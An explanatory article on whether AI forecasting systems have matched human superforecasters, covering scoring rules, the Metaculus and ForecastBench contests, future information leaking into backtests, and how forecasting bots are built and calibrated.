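# "The AI Superforecasters Are Here": the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay and the evidence on AI forecasting

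## What a superforecaster is and how forecasts are scored

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 2 July 2026, Scott Alexander argued that AI systems built for forecasting now predict world events about as well as the best human forecasters, and that the two are "too close to clearly tell apart". Good human forecasters are scarce, and by Alexander's account a team of them costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while the AI forecast he ordered as a trial cost $8 and took five minutes. If the quality is the same, anyone can get advice that only a few institutions now buy.

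### Where superforecasters come from

The word "superforecaster" comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that eminent Cold War analysts contradicted one another on fundamentals, the columnist Tim Harford writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock began collecting predictions precise enough to turn out right or wrong, then waited to see which were right. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the specialists had done barely better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

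From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting geopolitical events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers and won by a wide margin each year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) credits the win to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best together, and combining everyone's forecasts well.

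Much of the evidence is experimental. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes, and the more effective version taught people to ask how often similar things had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones, and teams beat people working alone.

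After the first year the researchers put the sixty top performers, about 2% of the forecasters, in five teams of twelve, partly to test whether they had only been lucky. If so, their second-year scores should have fallen back toward the average, but they didn't. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, the superforecasters' forecasts from the first week were about as accurate as those untrained individuals made in the last week, when much more was known. But since all sixty went into elite teams, the experiment can't separate their talent from the benefit of working with other top forecasters. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015), a later paper, calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created", which seems fair.

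Much of the project's accuracy also came from how it combined forecasts. It converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean, and raised the result to a power estimated from past data. For example, forecasts of 60% and 75% are odds of 1.5 and 3, with a geometric mean of about 2.1, or 68%. If the power is 2, the odds become 4.5, or 82%. Pushing the combined forecast toward certainty makes sense when each person has different evidence, because all the evidence together justifies more confidence than any one piece does. The full method, which also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, beat a plain average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

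### Which humans?

Whether AI has caught up with "the best humans" depends on which group is meant, and people arguing about it often switch between groups.

A superforecaster is anyone with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. With a capital S, the word is a trademark of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, and refers to someone the company has certified. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's reply to Alexander, Warren Hatch writes that candidates must answer at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider them. He also says that superforecasting is a team process, in which the useful signal comes from combining the judgments of a diverse group of trained people. Good Judgment sells that process and is building its own AI tools, so it has a commercial reason to guard the term.

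Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities on public questions, pays its own elite group of Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom it selects for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In its answer to Hatch, Metaculus stated that every Pro has forecast on at least 176 questions that have since resolved, that the median Pro has forecast on over 900, and that by its estimates all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the site's forecasters. Metaculus has a stake here too, because its *Pro Forecasters* page offers the Pros' services to clients. Neither side compared the two groups on the same questions.

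The Metaculus Community Prediction is a median of all users' forecasts on a question, with more weight on recent ones. It is much harder to beat than an average amateur's forecast, because a median filters out much of the individual error. According to Metaculus, it would have placed in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

Forecasts can also be compared with prediction market prices. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 60 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 60%. This estimate can be badly off when few people trade in the market.

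*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 500 members of the general public through Facebook advertisements and the survey site Prolific, gave each of them twenty questions and an hour, and took the median answer. It followed much the same procedure with 39 superforecasters, but gave them nine days and included a stage of group discussion. The benchmark's "superforecaster" score is therefore the score of a group median, built from about eight forecasts per question, and is probably harder to match than a typical superforecaster's score.

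The meaning of a headline about AI forecasting depends on these distinctions. For example, Metaculus's review of the field, *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), lists claims that AI has matched superforecasters, including one based on a comparison with a human crowd.

### Why "85% right" says nothing

A forecaster who gets 85% of questions right may or may not be skilled, depending on how hard the questions were. As the Astral Codex Ten essay points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Serious questions can have the same problem. In the contest for AI forecasters that Metaculus ran in spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

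Counting right answers also ignores the probabilities. The Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts were on the correct side of 50% about 86% of the time, but a 51% forecast counts as much toward that figure as a 99% one. A useful score has to reward justified confidence and penalize overconfidence.

A good forecaster should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. They must also discriminate, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who had said 33% on every yes-or-no question in that spring contest would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

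### The scores

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. If f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (The Good Judgment studies used an older version that adds the errors on both outcomes, which doubles the figures for yes-or-no questions.)

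The square is there for a reason. Suppose an event's true probability is p. A forecaster who says f will on average score

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster who believes p gets the best expected score by forecasting p. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". A simpler rule, such as scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a die roll, where someone who knows that the chance of a six is one in six would score higher on average under this rule by saying 5%.

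No forecaster can remove the second term, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Even a forecaster who always gives the true probability can therefore get very different Brier scores on different sets of questions. Two Brier scores are comparable only if the questions are the same or the scores are adjusted for difficulty.

ForecastBench now reports its results on a friendlier scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

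Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

An average Brier score of 0.09 converts to a Brier Index of 70%, and always saying 50% gives an index of 50%. Although the index is written as a percentage, it isn't the share of answers that were correct. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has a Brier Index of 51%.

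Metaculus bases its scores on logarithms instead. A forecaster's log score on a question is ln(p), the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The log score is also proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event occurs and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

From this comes the peer score, which measures a forecaster against everyone else on the same question:

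peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

A higher peer score is better, and the scores of all participants on a question add up to zero. Metaculus normally averages the score over the time a question is open; a "spot" peer score uses the forecasts at a single moment. Because everyone faces the same question, an easy one gives nobody an advantage. But the score depends on who else is forecasting. The Community Prediction averages 14.8 against ordinary Metaculus users, and a bot that scores 14.8 against other bots may not be equally good.

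For comparing two sides, Metaculus uses the head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot's probability ÷ Pro's probability)

Both probabilities are the ones given to what happened. Zero means equal, and a positive score favours the bot.

### One question, two forecasters

Suppose a bot gives an event a 60% chance and a Pro gives it 75%.

| | Bot's Brier score | Pro's Brier score | Bot's head-to-head score |
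|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.16 | 0.0625 | −22.3 |
| It does not happen | 0.36 | 0.5625 | +47.0 |

In the second row, the head-to-head score uses the probabilities of "no", which are 40% for the bot and 25% for the Pro. The Pro wins if the event happens and the bot wins if it doesn't, regardless of which one understood the situation better.

Suppose the Pro is exactly right and the true chance is 75%. The bot still wins one time in four, and it wins by more than twice as much as it loses by the rest of the time. Over many such questions, the bot's head-to-head score would average about −5. The typical swing on a single question (the standard deviation) is about 30, six times the size of that average.

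The swings shrink slowly, with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 independent questions of this kind, the average would still have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a real deficit of 5 points could easily go undetected. The margin falls to 5 points after about 140 questions. Questions are often not independent, since several may depend on the same war or election, and 100 such questions provide less information than 100 independent ones.

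### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

A confidence interval expresses that margin of error. If the sampling were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average difference. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with the two sides being equally good, but also with any other difference inside the interval.

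A p-value is how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally accurate. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecaster-level accuracy, meaning that their p-values were above 0.05. The top system's p-value was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would put it at least that far behind about four times in ten. This does not mean there is a 41% probability that they are equally accurate, and it does not come close to showing that they are.

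A contest with only one question can't distinguish any forecaster from another, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that forecasters are equally good. Showing that requires an interval narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter in practice, which is why the interval is usually more informative than the p-value. In spring 2026, Metaculus put the bots' average head-to-head score against its Pros at −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to +2.37. The lower end is almost exactly the deficit of the bot in the example, which says 60% when the right answer is 75%. The contest therefore ruled out a very large human lead, but not a human lead of that size or a small lead for the bots.

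Most claims of "parity" between AI and human forecasters are based on data that cannot show which is more accurate. Such claims are stronger when they are based on more questions and when the AI and human forecasters worked under more similar conditions.

### The three main tests

Most of the evidence comes from three ongoing comparisons. All three use questions that nobody can answer yet when the forecasts are made, so an AI system cannot have learned the answers in training.

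The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. It has two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting sites, such as Metaculus. Dataset questions come from templates applied to data series, such as the number of protests in a country or the price of a share. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and newer AI systems answer newer questions, so ForecastBench uses a statistical adjustment for question difficulty to compare them.

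FutureEval is Metaculus's programme of AI tests. One part tests base models (general-purpose language models as released) with a short fixed prompt and a summary of the news. Another is a seasonal contest for bots, with $50,000 in prizes. Many of these bots have a scaffold, a program that runs the language model's searches, repeats its forecasts and combines them. Ten Pros answer about a hundred of the same questions, and Metaculus compares their median forecast with that of the ten best bots, using the average instead for numerical questions. It picks those ten bots by their results on the other questions, so that none is chosen because of a lucky run on the questions the Pros answered.

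The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots together. Metaculus runs this four-month contest three times a year, with about four new questions a week and a prize pool of $5,000. Each entrant's total is the sum of their peer scores over some fifty or sixty questions. More than a thousand people took part in spring 2026. In a field that large, somebody will get very lucky, so a bot's rank in one Cup is weaker evidence of skill than its record over several.

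## 2024 to autumn 2025: human experts clearly ahead

From summer 2024 to autumn 2025, expert human forecasters led AI systems on ForecastBench and in every contest Metaculus held between bots and its Pros. Results from 2026 have superseded these, but the older results are still the baseline for measuring how fast the systems improved. There were also several premature announcements during this period that AI had caught up.

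### Four contests against the Pros

Metaculus first set a team of bots against ten Pros in the third quarter of 2024, and repeated the contest in each of the next three quarters. In the last contest, in spring 2025, 96 bots answered 348 questions, and Metaculus compared the bots with the Pros on 93 that the Pros had also answered. The bots had two hours to answer each question, while the Pros had two days and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

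| Contest | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. A forecaster who randomly said 21% or 79% on fair coin tosses would lose by about the same margin to one who always said 50%. The p-value for the spring 2025 result was 0.00001, so luck is not a plausible explanation. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions, the ten Pros took the first ten places.

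The gap did not shrink over that year. If anything, the bots' score got worse, though the intervals overlap too much to establish a real decline. One reason may be that the 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, while the first quarter of 2025 added numerical and multiple-choice ones, as Wilson and Bash explained in their report for Metaculus on that quarter. The bots did especially badly on multiple choice, but even on yes-or-no questions alone they scored −14.8 in spring 2025, no better than the year before. The Pros had also had a year to practise working as a team.

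Even so, the bots were probably improving. Metaculus ran one bot on OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly the same prompt throughout, and it fell from 4th place in the first contest to 82nd out of 96 in the fourth as newer models entered.

Some of the Pros' advantage came from getting basic facts right. In the fourth quarter of 2024, one question asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The single bot representing the bot side that quarter put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when it was really $3.6 trillion, and gave a 3% chance. The Pros said 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot won the question by 124 points because of its error. Over the whole contest, the Pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with a difference of 26 percentage points for the bot.

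None of this describes the current position: by spring 2026 the bots' average deficit had almost disappeared.

### The October 2025 ForecastBench update

ForecastBench showed a smaller human lead. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in October 2025, reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Superforecasters had covered 68% of that distance and GPT-4.5 60%. The median forecast of the general public had dropped from second on the leaderboard a year earlier to 22nd.

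These figures may have overstated or understated the AI models' forecasting ability. The models had simple prompts and no access to news, which must have made their forecasts worse. But the prompts for market questions included a recent market forecast, and GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the forecasts it was shown and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had also answered no questions in common, so the comparison between them depended entirely on the statistical adjustment.

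The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extended that trend and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They projected earlier dates for each kind of question separately, June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. This is probably because different models led on each kind, while a high overall score requires one model to do well on both.

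This projection was also slightly too late. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months ahead of its central estimate.

### Ten years or one?

Other people's guesses varied far more. The statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver had said in 2024 that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters. In July 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about that estimate on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025). Silver thought it was still "probably about right", while Cowen said one to two years.

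Silver argued that forecasting differs from the mathematics problems on which AI was doing so well, because the inputs to a forecast keep changing while you work on it. He pointed out that language models were still very bad at poker, where a player has to adapt quickly to opponents. Cowen, by contrast, thought superforecasters were no Einsteins: "They just have good methods, and they're disciplined." He suspected it would be enough for five of them to write a five-page prompt for GPT-5, which was about to come out.

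Cowen's date has held up much better than Silver's. Philip Tetlock told Cowen that the Forecasting Research Institute's best guess was some time in 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025). Cowen's remark about the prompt looks weaker, because the Metaculus contests suggested that the choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. In spring 2025, a bot that gave OpenAI's o3 model a news summary and a prompt of about thirty lines came second out of 96.

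Metaculus later made its own projection for models given only a simple prompt and some news. In May 2026 the best of these models trailed the Pros by about 16 points of peer score, and a linear extrapolation had them catching up around June 2027. More elaborate bots caught up sooner, as the spring 2026 contest showed. Metaculus's projection also includes numerical and multiple-choice questions, while ForecastBench's uses only yes-or-no questions.

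### Early announcements of parity

Some researchers announced that AI had matched human forecasters while live tests still showed humans ahead. They relied on backtesting, which means asking a system about events whose outcomes are already known while trying to hide everything published after a chosen date. A backtest takes hours rather than the months a live test can take.

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made the most widely publicized claim in a four-page report called *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Its bot, FiveThirtyNine or 539, was GPT-4o with a prompt and search results. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the bot had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the Metaculus crowd's 0.0952.

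That tiny lead depended on rescaling the bot's forecasts away from 50%. Before the rescaling its score was 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique from September 2024, asked whether the bot would still win if the human forecasts got the same treatment. (FutureSearch builds AI forecasting tools, and acknowledged that much of its work would be obsolete if such simple systems were superhuman.)

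A bigger problem was that the result did not hold up on other questions. Danny Halawi, lead author of a paper on a rival system, ran 539's code on 324 newer questions and got a Brier score of 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. That deficit is thirty times the lead the Center had reported.

People who tried the bot also found strange answers. It gave one user a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance that it would have one before 2040, two forecasts that can't both be right. Scott Alexander was among the sceptics at the time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), he described how the bot treated other questions about Joe Biden's presidency as the familiar question of whether Biden was too old to be president.

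Another paper from 2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reported that the combined forecasts of twelve language models were about as accurate as those of a human crowd. It used 31 questions and counted two groups as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. As FutureSearch pointed out, the human crowd scored about 0.19, so by this standard it was also equivalent to someone who said 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25.

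Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), who work for the hedge fund Bridgewater, made a much more careful case in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system combines the forecasts of several AI agents that search the news independently. In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions, it scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 (p = 0.15). To address the objection about rescaling, they applied the most favorable correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, and the AI system still came out slightly ahead.

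The system did less well on harder questions. Alur and colleagues tested it on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology from busy prediction markets. It scored 0.126, while copying the market price would have scored 0.111.

The researchers also ran a live test in August 2025, asking the system about markets that were still open, 64 of which closed in time to be scored. The system scored better than the market, 0.100 to 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to tell the two apart, as the researchers said. The test included no superforecasters, and all 64 markets closed within eleven days, so it did not measure longer-range forecasting.

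In 2025, the evidence that AI could match the best human forecasters still came mainly from backtests, which are very hard to do properly. Larger live tests have since provided better evidence that AI can compete with them.

### How the future leaks into a backtest

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a system would have forecast on 21 July 2024. The system needs to search the web, so the researcher limits its searches to pages published by that date. Later information can still appear in the results.

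Some web pages carry the wrong date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, restricted to the months before the announcement. One of the results was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize.

Other pages have the right date but have changed since. When Alur and colleagues searched for shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, they got the price from July 2025 because the page had a live price display. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi returned his current Wikipedia page, which included a tournament he played in 2025.

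This may have affected 539. One of its test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff in October 2023, and the top result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The bot's code checked for tags recording when an article was last changed, but these tags are often unreliable.

The order of search results can hint at later events even when the pages are old and unaltered, because search engines rank old pages using current information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Those results would have given a forecaster in 2018 a hint about the pandemic. Removing pages that mention later events doesn't solve this, because the hint comes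 from the ranking.

The language model may also have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but they mean it as a guide for users, and the training data can include later information. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Alur and colleagues' report gives the cutoff for o3, the model they mainly used, as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. Both dates are earlier than their test questions, so the discrepancy probably didn't affect the results.

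Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date doesn't help either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably date their own knowledge.

The choice of questions in a backtest sometimes reveals the answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a 2025 backtest could score this question only if she had already died. A system that can detect it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no.

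It is uncertain how much all this inflated the published results, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that it did. Alur and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and removing everything an automated checker had flagged raised their system's Brier score slightly, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is only partly reassuring, because the checker had caught 16 of 25 real leaks in a sample they checked by hand, and the test doesn't measure the effect of the leaks that the checker missed.

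They also tried one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models on their harder set of questions. It scored 0.108, better than the market and every other model they tested. They called this result "a mirage" because 17% of the model's searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

The strongest claims of parity from 2026 are based on live questions, so the objection to backtesting does not apply to them.

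### A bot in the top ten

In September 2025, a system built by the British start-up Mantic finished eighth out of 549 in the Summer Metaculus Cup, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). This was the first live result to surprise many people. No bot had reached the top ten before, and the best one in the previous Cup had come 25th. Participants had expected the leading AI to score about 40% as well as the top humans, according to *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a *TIME* article, and Mantic managed over 80%. A few months earlier, Mantic's bot had been on the team that lost to the Pros by 20 points.

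Bots have done better in later Cups, and Ben Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, advised caution about the result at the time. The contest had only 60 questions, and the size of the field was misleading because most people skipped many of them. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 37th that summer, in the top 7% of all entrants, but it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

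## Autumn 2025 to June 2026: how specialised forecasting systems were built

After the Metaculus contest of early 2025, Wilson and Bash concluded that a bot's accuracy depended mostly on its language model, and that clever prompts and extra software added little. By autumn, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey by Metaculus (2026) were using a frontier model, one of the most capable available, so a good model no longer set a bot apart. In *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, grace_mclain (2026) reported that the choice of scaffold, the prompts and software around the model, now made a much larger difference.

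The best scaffolds had a lot in common. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) describes the scaffold built by Cassi, a forecasting company. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its design had changed little by July 2026, when the scaffold led the AI entrants on ForecastBench.

### From the question to a first forecast

Mantic's engineers use the example question "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in 2026.

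The first step in forecasting an event is to establish what would count as that event. If the question is about an attack on Venezuela, for example, whether a strike on a boat at sea counts could matter more than political analysis. When Alur and colleagues tested their system, the AIA Forecaster, on prediction markets, they first had a language model merge each market's title and rules into one yes-or-no question.

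A bot asked whether a strike will happen may find reports of an earlier one, treat the question as already settled and answer 99%. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, one participant reported losing 90 points of peer score by not telling the bot to assume that the event hadn't happened yet. That is nearly five times what the winning bot earned on an average question.

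Cassi's system next splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For Venezuela, these might cover the military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the state of the Venezuelan economy. The system retrieves pages through the search service Tavily and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. In a live forecast, the date filter keeps the system from treating last month's troop movements as current, while in a backtest it has to exclude information from after the forecast date.

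Repeated searching works better than a single round. The AIA Forecaster's agents read the results of one search before choosing the next. In the backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.123 without search to 0.114. When the model wrote three queries in advance, it scored 0.117 with the same search service, and with another service it did hardly better than without search.

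Leaks may have exaggerated the benefit of search in that backtest, but the benefit was far larger in the live test of August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, and the latter is worse than the score from always answering 50%. The model's knowledge ended more than a year before the test and the markets closed within days, so many of them probably depended on recent news.

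GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 contest for bots, searches more widely. According to its maker, it runs several research services at once, opens the web pages that will settle the question, and takes screenshots for GPT-5 to read. Reading those pages should help with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, where forecasters know in advance where the answer will appear. Metaculus passed on the maker's description without endorsing it as the reason for the win.

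The next step is to estimate a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. One participant in the spring survey called this "the single biggest lever". That team's bot started from a base rate for the type of question, and the language model could move the forecast only a limited distance from it. Metaculus's own simple bots use a less formal method. Their prompt instructs the model to state how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then to describe one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

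Mantic has the model describe when the event might happen under several scenarios and give each scenario a weight. For instance, the model might give a weight of 30% to a rapid escalation, with a 50% chance of an attack before the deadline, and 70% to a continued standoff, with a 5% chance. The forecast is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%.

### Combining several forecasts

The same model can give quite different answers to the same question, because it finds different articles or because its output is partly random. Most scaffolds therefore collect several forecasts and combine them, often by taking the median. If the forecasts in ascending order are p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

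median = the middle forecast, if n is odd

median = (pₙ⸝₂ + pₙ⸝₂₊₁) ÷ 2, the average of the middle two, if n is even

Suppose five runs on the Venezuela question give 12%, 15%, 20%, 22% and 60%, the last because the model misread an old article. The median is 20% and the mean is 25.8%. If the last run had given 95%, the mean would have risen to 32.8%, but the median would still be 20%.

Alur and colleagues measured what different ways of combining forecasts were worth on the 498 questions:

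| Version of the AIA Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten forecasts | 0.1138 |
| Ten forecasts, reviewed by a model that cannot search | 0.1168 |
| Ten forecasts, reviewed by a model that can search | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten forecasts, then recalibrated | 0.1076 |

Surprisingly, the language model in the fourth row, which read all ten arguments and wrote its own forecast, did worse than the mean of the ten forecasts because it gave too much weight to outliers. The researchers got better results by having this "supervisor" find the points on which the ten forecasts differed and look them up. They used its forecast only when it reported high confidence in the change, and otherwise kept the mean.

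Even so, it isn't clear that the supervisor improves the forecasts, because the paper reports the same score, 0.1076, for the full system and for a plain mean with recalibration.

Cassi's system combines forecasts from two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, and has another model analyse their reasoning and produce the final number. If the question comes from a forecasting site or market, the system also compares its forecast with the market price, and when the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This check lowered Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, at a time when the best AI systems trailed the superforecasters by 0.017. Some of the credit belongs to the people trading in those markets, and the check doesn't help on questions that no market covers.

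The company xAI tied with Cassi for second place on ForecastBench in January 2026, behind the superforecasters, using a much simpler system. It gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and ordinary search tools, then averaged eight of the model's forecasts. But xAI used its own unreleased model, so the tie doesn't show that Cassi's extra steps were useless.

### Correcting the probabilities

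Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged. One question was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. o3 wrote that the record had stood for 14 years, estimated the chance of his losing it in any given week at about 0.13%, and then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to be safe.

If a system hedges consistently, a formula can undo it. Platt scaling takes a forecast p and returns a corrected forecast q:

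ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b

This is a logistic curve. A developer fits a and b to a set of past forecasts by choosing the values that make the actual outcomes most probable. If a is above 1, the correction pushes forecasts away from 50%, and if a is below 1, it pulls them toward 50%. The other number, b, shifts every forecast up or down, which helps if a bot tends to give "yes" too high a probability.

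When b is zero, the formula raises the odds to the power a. In the Venezuela example, the median of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. With a equal to √3, or about 1.73, these become 0.25^1.73 ≈ 0.091, a probability of 8.3%. The same correction raises o3's 97% for the swimmer to 99.8%.

The Good Judgment Project used the same step because its volunteers had different evidence. Ten runs of one model use mostly the same evidence, so here the step mainly corrects for probabilities that are too close to 50%.

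Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it, to avoid tuning the system to its own test. Recalibration lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than four times the improvement from the supervisor. When they fitted the formula to a different set of questions, the score fell only to 0.1104, so a correction learned on one set may lose much of its benefit on another.

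It can also make forecasts worse. Moving a forecast from 20% to 8.3% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen less than about 14% of the time, the midpoint between the two numbers. If the bot was already well calibrated, they happen about 20% of the time, so the change would worsen its expected score.

This may be what happened as the models improved. Metaculus calculated that recalibration would have lowered the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in the first half of 2025. But Cassi doesn't recalibrate, because it finds that current models are already broadly well calibrated. Metaculus's *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, bots that pushed their forecasts toward the extremes tended to score somewhat worse than others. Several bot makers tried the technique and abandoned it.

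A cap works in the other direction, by forbidding forecasts above, say, 98% or below 2%. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 98% loses about 2 points if the event happens and gains about 300 if it doesn't. The cap therefore raises the average score if more than about one in 160 of those near-certain forecasts is wrong, which seems likely for a bot that sometimes misreads the question.

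### What a scaffold is worth

In Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot running the same base model by 5 to 11 points of peer score per question. Base models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the scaffolds' advantage equals between six and twelve months of base-model progress. Metaculus's claim that good scaffolding is worth "9 months" comes from the middle of that range.

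That estimate is rough and probably too high for most scaffolds, because the five bots were the top finishers, and top finishers have usually been lucky as well as good. A company can also get a gain of this size by using a higher reasoning setting instead of building anything. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 with the same prompt at two reasoning settings, and the bot averaged 4.6 points on standard and 11.3 on high. More reasoning helped in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared this way.

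In the autumn survey, prize-winning bot makers called a language model about 28 times per question, against 7 for the others, and used an average of 1.75 research sources, against 1. The top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, while the bottom half of the winners spent $0.50. Of the top 15, 47% capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the bottom half.

These are only correlations, based on 39 people's descriptions of their own work. Someone who pays for 28 calls per question may also test more carefully or use a better model, and any of those could explain the score. Spending isn't the only factor. FutureSearch describes a system that uses six research agents, takes the median of three forecasts and costs about $0.60 per question. Development time had almost no correlation with the score, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026.

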